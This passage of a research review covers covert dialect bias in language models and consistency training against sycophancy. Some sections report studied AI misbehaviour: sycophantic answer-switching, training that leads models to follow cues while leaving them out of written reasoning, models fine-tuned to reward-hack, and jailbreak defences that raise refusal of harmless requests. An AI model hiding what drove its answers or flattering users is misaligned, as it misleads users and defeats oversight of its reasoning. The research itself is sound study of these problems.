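| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of 1933 stereotypes, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Strength of 1933 stereotypes, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. If the logarithms are natural, a strength of 0.187 means switching to African American English raised the probabilities of the stereotypical adjectives by about a fifth relative to other adjectives.

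The gap between overt and covert bias widened because overt bias decreased. The paper also says that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that. It used only nine prompts per condition, and OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback training between the two models.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Aligning to What?* by doing the training themselves. They started with the base version of Llama 3 8B and applied three training methods, using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. DPO and ORPO learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while RLOO uses a reward model. None of the three changed the overall pattern of covert bias much, but overt bias shifted more easily.

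With the matched tweets, DPO raised the adjectives' scores by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly all the scores rose by similar amounts, so the differences between them, and therefore the stereotype, remained almost intact. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions before DPO reduced the average shift to 0.053. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that such fine-tuning, which developers usually do before training on preferences, makes existing biases harder to change.

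The researchers also had GPT-3.5 translate the preference data into African American English, in case the bias arose because the model had seen too little of the dialect. The overall pattern of bias persisted after training on the translations.

These experiments are weaker evidence about commercial safety training. All of the models still had unfavourable overt associations with African Americans, unlike GPT-3.5, so the training had not reduced overt bias as much as OpenAI's had. Llama 3's covert bias was also more complicated than the older models'. Llama 3 associated both the most and the least favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English.

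Neither paper shows that feedback training cannot reduce covert bias. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

### Pairing words with "black" and "white"

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that safety training can make some biases worse. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta made by training the base model further to be helpful and safe.

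The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. An "implicit" prompt gives the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The matching "explicit" prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement that pairs the same words. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or words for innocence and guilt. The word-pairing test is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words and faces into paired categories.

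The table shows the percentage of answers that linked "black", or a typically Black name, with the negative word. An unbiased model would score about 0% on the statements and 50% on the pairings.

| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | 49.6 | 8.1 |
| Word pairing | 64.1 | 91.4 |
| Word pairing, "purely as colors" | – | 93.6 |
| Word pairing with names | – | 38.5 |

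Alignment made the model reject most of the biased statements but pair "black" with negative words more often. Telling it to treat "black" purely as a colour made almost no difference. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model chose the anti-Black pairing 38.5% of the time. The other 61.5% may include refusals, because the measure counts any answer other than an anti-Black pairing as unbiased.

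Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model interprets "black" and "white" as colours unless the context clearly concerns race. Its safeguards against racist answers then do not engage. They examined this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. As the model processed the question, they replaced the placeholder's activations with those for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts. They then measured

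race-blind score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

averaged over the layers that supplied the activations. The aligned model scored 0.188 with activations from the ordinary pairing prompts and 0.189 with those from the colour-only prompts, so it processed the two almost identically. With names, the score was −0.345, a strong shift towards race. The base model scored −0.022 on the ordinary prompts, close to an even balance.

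Sun and colleagues next tested whether adding the racial meaning would reduce the bias. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the pairing prompts. The share of anti-Black pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The edit worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

Fine-tuning the model with LoRA on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms had a larger effect, lowering the share to 42.4%. It also reduced agreement with the explicit statements from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers were trained. Adversarial training and projection take the opposite approach and try to erase race from a model's representations.

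Before fine-tuning, the aligned 8B model accepted 61.1% of the biased statements, even though they made the racial meaning clearer, whereas the 70B model accepted only 8.1%. This complicates the explanation, because Sun and colleagues tested their mechanism on a model whose safeguards often failed anyway.

The fine-tuning examples also taught more than the meaning of two words. One target answer said that Black and White leaders face different expectations because of societal biases, so the model may have learned to talk about unfairness whenever it saw these words. After fine-tuning on all layers, it gave no clear answer to 16.8% of the questions in a follow-up test, up from 0.7%. Inserting activations is a cleaner test of the mechanism, but it left bias at 71.2%, far above 50%. Either the edit only partly restored the racial meaning, or something else contributes to the bias.

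### Does word pairing measure racial bias?

The colour-only result suggests that the pairing test may not have measured racial bias. English has many phrases that link black with danger or evil, and a model could pair the colour with "grenade" for that reason. The ambiguity arose when researchers adapted the psychological test for language models by replacing pictures of black and white faces with the words "black" and "white", as *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) describes.

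If Sun and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the aligned model is mostly not representing race when it gives these answers. They count an association as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is reasonable for identifying answers that might offend or harm a reader, but an answer that meets it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black person worse. In the version with names, which most clearly concerns people, anti-Black pairings made up less than half of the answers.

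The percentages are also a poor measure of how strong an association is. The model had to use each word once, and the researchers recorded only its most likely answer, so a model that only slightly preferred the anti-Black pairing in every prompt would score 100%.

Part of the apparent increase may come from better instruction-following. Base models often follow instructions poorly, and arbitrary answers to these prompts would score near 50%. Alignment could therefore have raised the score from 64.1% to 91.4% partly by making the model express an existing association more consistently. The base model's 49.6% agreement with explicit statements is also close to what random answers would produce.

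Other studies let the model assign a longer list of words freely and calculate

bias = share of one set of words paired stereotypically + the same share for the opposite set − 1

A score of 0 means no overall association, and 1 means a complete one. If a model assigns 80% of the negative words to one group and 80% of the positive words to the other, it scores 0.6.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in medical settings to test ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models. The average score for race was 0.61. The labels included "African American patients" and "Caucasian patients", so colour symbolism can't explain the whole result.

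The study also tested whether word pairings predict decisions. In one example, the model sorted words such as "leader" and "timid" between the names Jeffery and Anna. In a separate session, it wrote profiles of two surgeons with those names and decided who should take a "confident" role and who a "submissive" one. Across the tests, stronger associations predicted more stereotypical decisions. This is evidence that the pairings matter, but the two tasks are similar, since both require the model to assign contrasting words to two people. The results don't show how often a model would make a biased decision about a real patient.

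Studies of other languages also link models' associations with their decisions. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) had models assign adjectives to two writers, one of whom used dialect. According to a summary in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026), the models tended to describe the dialect writers as uneducated or careless, and these associations affected simulated hiring decisions.

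Oldenhof and colleagues studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that mixes in words from Moroccan languages, Sranan and other languages. Models associated its vocabulary with people from migrant backgrounds, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. The association also appeared when the researchers asked the models directly, so indirect tests don't always reveal associations that direct questions would miss. The association is also partly accurate, since Straattaal developed among migrants and their children. Oldenhof and colleagues caution that "implicit" describes how researchers elicited a model's attitude. In psychology, the term refers to automatic mental processes, which may have no equivalent in a language model.

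It is unclear whether more reasoning reduces bias. Jia and colleagues found that a model's reasoning ability did not significantly reduce bias, while *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduced bias on word-pairing tests in some cases.

### Training a model to rate both dialects alike

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of "black" and "white" by returning to matched texts, which can also serve as training data. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller OpenAI model to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated each tweet alone, then rated both versions side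 by side, as an employer might compare two applicants. The researchers measured bias by

d = average difference in rating / standard deviation of the differences

When rating tweets one at a time, all three models generally scored the standard version higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Side-by-side comparison usually increased the differences. With DeepSeek-V3, the size of d exceeded 0.5 for 8 of the 12 traits in individual ratings and for 11 in comparisons. The average increase in d was 52%. Other versions of Llama did not show such a consistent increase, so the effect depends on the model.

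Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompts made the bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts earlier work, but the tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues measured overt bias by naming a race without showing any dialect, whereas these prompts included text in the dialect and named it. A model could have favourable overt associations with African Americans and still mark down a text labelled as African American English.

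Kondapally and colleagues then tried *counterfactual fine-tuning*, which trains a model to give the same output when only an irrelevant detail of the input changes. They used Llama 3.1 8B's original rating of each standard tweet as the target for both versions. If the model had rated the standard version 4 for intelligence and the other version 3, training pushed the second rating towards 4. They chose the standard ratings because these were less negative. This reduces the risk of levelling down, but it makes one dialect the reference point for the other.

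When the model rated new tweets one at a time, the size of d fell for half of the traits and rose for several others. The paper's introduction lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication among the traits that improved, but its results section reports increased bias for all three. In side-by-side comparisons, the size of d fell for four traits and rose for eight.

The measure itself may explain some of the increases, because d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If training halves the average difference from 0.4 to 0.2 but also reduces the standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.3, d rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. A rise in d alone therefore doesn't prove that the ratings became more unequal.

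The uneven results in side-by-side comparisons are less surprising given that the model was trained only on separate ratings. It could learn to rate two versions of a tweet more similarly when it saw them separately, without learning to ignore dialect in general. Prompting the model to be fair reduced bias in side-by-side comparisons and, for several traits, in separate ratings, sometimes more than fine-tuning did. However, the results varied more with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next.

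### What penalising offensive statements teaches

Safety training appears to make models respond more to words that name an identity than to other signs of it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Users either stated their identity, for example by saying they were Black, or wrote the instruction in a dialect such as African American English.

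The models refused more often when told that the user was Black, but almost never refused when the user wrote in a dialect. Answers to dialect users were slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia, but more negative on sensitive subjects, especially politics and religion. Dialect users therefore got more direct answers with less protection from hostile content. Haq and Saldías used a single instruction for each dialect, and the one in African American English began with "Yo", so the models may have been responding partly to its informal tone.

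One would expect this pattern from how feedback training usually works. A person or reward model judges answers to one prompt at a time. If a chatbot agrees that Black people are dangerous, the problem is visible in that answer, and training makes similar answers less likely. But a rating of 3 out of 5 for a speaker's intelligence is not offensive by itself. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares that rating with the 4 the model gives to the same message in Standard American English.

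Penalising offensive statements teaches a model to avoid certain answers in situations where they would be recognisably racist, but gives it no direct reason to stop judging people by their dialect. Covert bias would still fall if it depended on the same weights as overt bias, but results from Hofmann and colleagues and from Barnhart and colleagues suggest that the two are largely separate. The reward model can also add to the problem. According to Haq and Saldías, Mire and colleagues found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with African American texts.

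Developers could penalise covert bias more directly by giving the model the same request in two dialects and scoring how much its answers differ. The mixed results of counterfactual fine-tuning suggest that such training would have to make the model compare people and make decisions about them, as well as rate them separately.

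## Training a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue

Many details in a prompt, including dialect, can change a model's answer when they shouldn't. Another is a *cue*, text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". A model that adopts an opinion because the user stated it is *sycophantic*. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would to the same prompt without it.

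Chatbots seem to acquire much of this weakness after pretraining. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of cue on five pretrained models and their chat versions. They counted how often a cue changed a right answer to the wrong answer that the cue named. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened 11 times with the pretrained model and about 5,950 times with the chat version. Three other pairs showed a similar contrast, but the pretrained Qwen 2.5 followed cues more often than its chat version. Reward models probably contribute, since they tend to favour answers that agree with the user.

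### Matching responses, activations or rates

Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) in 2024. BCT first records the model's response y to the plain question, then fine-tunes the model to give the same response when the cue is present:

BCT loss = −ln P(y | question with cue)

Suppose the model answers C to the plain question, but adding "I think the answer is B" cuts the probability of C to 0.2. The loss is 1.61, and it falls to 0.11 once training raises that probability to 0.9. The method doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, because the target is the model's own answer to the plain question, whether right or wrong.

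*Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, matches the model's internal computations instead:

ACT loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

Here h is a list of activations from the model in training, and h₀ is the corresponding list from a frozen copy of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the text at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because training on all positions was unstable. In a preliminary test, Irpan and colleagues copied the activations for the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the cued one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. ACT trains the model to produce the plain prompt's activations without any copying.

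*Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) constrains only how often the model gives the cued answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each version of the prompt and use reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent. T is 1 if the response in question gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't.

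Suppose B appears in 40% of responses with the cue (p) and 5% without it (p₀). A response that follows the cue scores −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't scores −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14, so training makes B less likely. The rewards shrink as the two rates converge and reach zero when they are equal. If p falls below p₀, the signs reverse and training makes B more likely again. This guards against the model learning to avoid whatever the user suggests.

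The methods also differ in how they treat the model's written reasoning. BCT trains the model towards a response to a prompt with no cue. That response never mentions a cue, so BCT discourages the model from noting the user's suggestion, even to reject it. RMCT's reward depends only on the final answer.

### Results on trained and untrained cues

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same answer with and without one kind of misleading cue. The training reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with that cue, and by an average of 37% with other kinds of cue. The effect may be smaller for other cues partly because of how models represent them. Gupta and colleagues found that cues with similar effects on the answer can correspond to different directions in a model's activations.

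Irpan and colleagues compared several kinds of training on newer models. The table shows how often the models avoided a user's wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the user made no suggestion. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B: avoids suggestion | Gemma 3 27B: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoids suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy |
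|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| BCT | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| ACT | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| BCT-style, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |

Both consistency methods, BCT and ACT, worked well on Gemma. Gemini was already less sycophantic, and BCT reduced its sycophancy by only 3.2 points. ACT's 0.7-point improvement is within the margin of error, and ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. DPO trained the models to prefer their response to the plain question over their response to the cued one, but it made Gemini more sycophantic. Using an older model's responses as targets cut Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, so it matters that the targets come from the model being trained.

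Irpan and colleagues also used these methods against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. On one test, BCT reduced the share of successful jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. ACT had smaller effects, reducing successful jailbreaks to 52.2% and answers to the harmless requests to 95.2%.

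BCT collects its target responses before training starts, so the model never trains on the mistakes it currently makes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write a new response to the cued prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model then computes how likely each word of that response would be without the cue, and training reduces

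ln P(word | with cue) − ln P₀(word | without cue)

where P₀ is the frozen copy's probability. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.4 with the cue and the frozen copy gives it 0.05 without, the difference is ln 8, or about 2.1. Across three models, this method lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. It also did less damage to other abilities. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks after BCT, but no more than about 7 after the new method. The drawback is that generating new responses throughout training takes more computation.

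### Helpful suggestions lose influence too

Users' suggestions are sometimes right, but tests of these methods have mostly used wrong ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested both. It trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, RMCT and attention consistency training (AttCT). AttCT comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) and matches the model's attention patterns. The training data contained 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, and the suggestion was right for 239 of them.

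All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models adopted each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they adopted both far less often, and the two rates fell by similar amounts. Depending on the method, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

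This follows from the objectives, since ignoring the cue is the surest way to be consistent. BCT may even train a model to reject a correct suggestion. The suggestion was correct on 239 questions, and on 144 of them it disagreed with Gemma's own answer, which was the training target.

Whether a model loses accuracy by ignoring users' suggestions depends on how reliable the users are. Suppose users answer four-option questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If a model gives answer B a 30% chance of being right and the user then suggests B, the model should raise that chance to about 84%, by Bayes' rule. If users' suggestions are no better than random, the chance should stay at 30%.

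Gupta and colleagues tried two variants of BCT to teach models this distinction. One shifted the training targets towards the suggestion, as if it had a fixed chance of being right. The other used the correct labels to replace wrong targets whenever the suggestion was right. Neither made the model selective, and they mostly weakened the training's effect on both correct and wrong suggestions. A more promising approach, which the paper credits to Wang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with suggestions that are right half the time. The resulting models kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

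All the training cues came before the question, and the consistency training methods worked much less well on cues placed after the answer options. With cues at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama follow them more. On Llama, RMCT's effect varied least with the cue's position. The same seemed true on Gemma, but the trained model had come to favour answer D, choosing it on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D appears to resist suggestions of any other answer.

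Putting cues in four positions during BCT made it work when the cue came at the end of the prompt too, but halved its effect on Llama when the cue came first. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to prompts without cues achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the cue used in BCT training, which means much of BCT's effect on Gemma didn't depend on showing it cues.

Gupta and colleagues also examined the attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Earlier work had identified a few heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Replacing these heads' activations with those from the uncued prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Doing the same for random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had therefore weakened this pathway without removing it, which may explain why cues in untrained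 positions still worked.

These were small models that answered with a single letter. BCT and RMCT were meant for models that reason in writing first, so the comparison may understate how well the two methods work.

### Making a sycophantic model worse

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well without the cue. If it doesn't, training can make the bad behaviour more consistent. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. According to an earlier version, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, they applied seven methods to 108 such models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

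The training generally reduced reward hacking and *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. But it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues note that the increase was statistically significant for ACT. Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training strengthens whichever behaviour stays stable when the prompt or the sampling changes. In their models, sycophancy was more stable than reward hacking.

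They recommend first reducing sycophancy by other means, then retesting for misbehaviour after consistency training. It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary chatbots, which were not deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced its answer. That reasoning is less useful if training removes mentions of a cue faster than it removes the cue's influence. Imran and colleagues tested for this problem in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, both of which reasoned before answering. They trained the models on questions that came with an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on harder questions with six kinds of cue, including a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

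BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the five untrained cues, the two methods worked equally well for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, RMCT reduced the cues' average influence, but BCT made the model follow the planted answer more often.

The researchers measured verbalisation, the share of responses that mentioned the cue, only on questions where adding the cue had switched the model to the cued answer. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases, both for the cue used in training and on average across the untrained cues. Further training on prompts with no cues did not have this effect, so the consistency objective had taught the models to leave the cue out of their reasoning even when it still changed their answers.

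The fall in mentions after BCT is unlikely to be fully explained by the comparison covering different questions before and after training. BCT may have fixed mainly the cases in which the model used to mention the cue, leaving those in which it never did. But RMCT reduced Llama's reliance on untrained cues by as much as BCT did, without a significant fall in mentions.

RMCT had two exceptions: gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue significantly less often, and mentions also fell in a separate experiment with two trained cues, though much less than with BCT. RMCT doesn't penalise mentions directly, but if nearly every response that mentions a cue also follows it, penalising the cued answer makes mentions rarer too.

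RMCT needed 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. However, RMCT took far more computation per question because it sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total.

### Finding biases that models don't mention

Even without consistency training, a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to its biases. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning and answers of five language models and found that the two were only moderately correlated, with most correlations below 0.6.

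*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated way to find biases that models leave out of their reasoning. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes features that might affect decisions. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. Another model discards features whose edits also changed something else, which removed 42% of the candidates. The program then runs the model being tested on both versions and examines the cases where the decision changed.

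Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, the model approves 90 only when the feature is present and 50 only when it is absent. The feature has raised the approval rate by 4 percentage points. If it had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 7 times in 10,000. The program sets a lower limit on this probability when it tests more features. With 50 features, the limit would be 10 in 10,000, so this result would pass. The program then reports the feature as an unmentioned bias if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the applications where the decision changed.

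The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured people with Black-sounding names, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. They also found biases that nobody had specified in advance. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for jobs that didn't require it. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision.

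To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour certain features, either secretly or openly. The program found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. However, it can only find biases that the first language model proposes. It also made errors with Grok 4.1 Fast, which often mentioned an applicant's likely race only to call it irrelevant. The program sometimes wrongly counted this as citing race as a reason.

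The paired applications are the kind of data that consistency training needs, but Arcuschin and colleagues did not train any models on them. Developers who do should compare the model's decisions directly after training, because BCT could make a bias harder to find in the reasoning without removing it.

### Equal answers for different groups

When the cue is race or gender, there is often no plain prompt whose answer can serve as the standard, because a request from a woman and the same request from a man both name a group. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore compare the two answers with each other. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or in whether a person is black or white. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer. In 379, such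 as requests for notable male or female film-makers, it should. In the rest, it is acceptable for the answer to change or stay the same.

The experiment started with a small Qwen model fine-tuned on text with no references to people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made this model more helpful but also more biased. The reward model was partly responsible because it scored answers slightly higher when they were paired with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Training therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to each group. The reward model also scored identical answers about 0.24 higher when the prompt named a white person or a man, but that alone would do no harm because the training compares only answers to the same prompt.

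Demir and colleagues tried four ways to counter this on the pairs where the group should not matter:

- *Response matching* penalises differences between the next-word probabilities for the two prompts, using the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as HEIMAT.
- *Reward symmetrisation* swaps the words for the group in each answer, scores the result under the other prompt, and averages the two scores. It doesn't penalise unequal scores as such, so an answer that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5.
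- *Reward expectation matching* penalises the gap between the average scores for the two prompts.
- *Transformed reward expectation matching* does the same, but first swaps the words for the group so that it can score both sets of answers under the same prompt. This removes the reward model's general preference for one prompt over the other.

Reward expectation matching closely resembles RMCT. Apart from a detail in how it estimates the averages, it adjusts the reward for each answer by

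−α × (average score for this prompt − average for the other prompt) × (this answer's score − average for this prompt)

Suppose answers to men score 6 on average and answers to women score 4, with α set to 0.1. An answer to a man that scores 8 loses 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and an answer to a woman that scores 6 gains 0.4. By itself, this adjustment could close the gap by making answers to men worse. The ordinary reward for good answers counteracts this. On prompts that mention no group, all four methods scored about as well as ordinary training.

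Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most biased model on two of the three multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests. It also received the lowest ratings from three language models that judged written answers, while the transformed version of reward expectation matching received the highest. All four methods slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none prevented it.

Response matching did well when the model had to choose from fixed answers but much worse when it wrote freely, so the kind of test matters. When a white person asked how to save money, the model gave general advice. When a black person asked the same question, it added references to black-led institutions and statistics about black savers. The penalty was small because the two answers used mostly similar words, but a few inserted phrases changed the meaning. On BBQ, a common multiple-choice test of bias,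 even the model from ordinary reinforcement learning looked less biased than the starting model.

Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of prompts, applying the penalties only to those where the group should not matter. According to the judges, these models still used information about the group when it was relevant. But on a benchmark of questions where the right answer depends on the group, transformed reward expectation matching did worse than ordinary training. The mixture also made the penalties less effective on one of the bias tests, where the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did without the penalties.

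The judges often gave the same score, but their agreement was only fair after allowing for chance, so small differences in the ratings mean little. All the prompts name the group, so the results don't show whether this training would reduce covert bias against a dialect.
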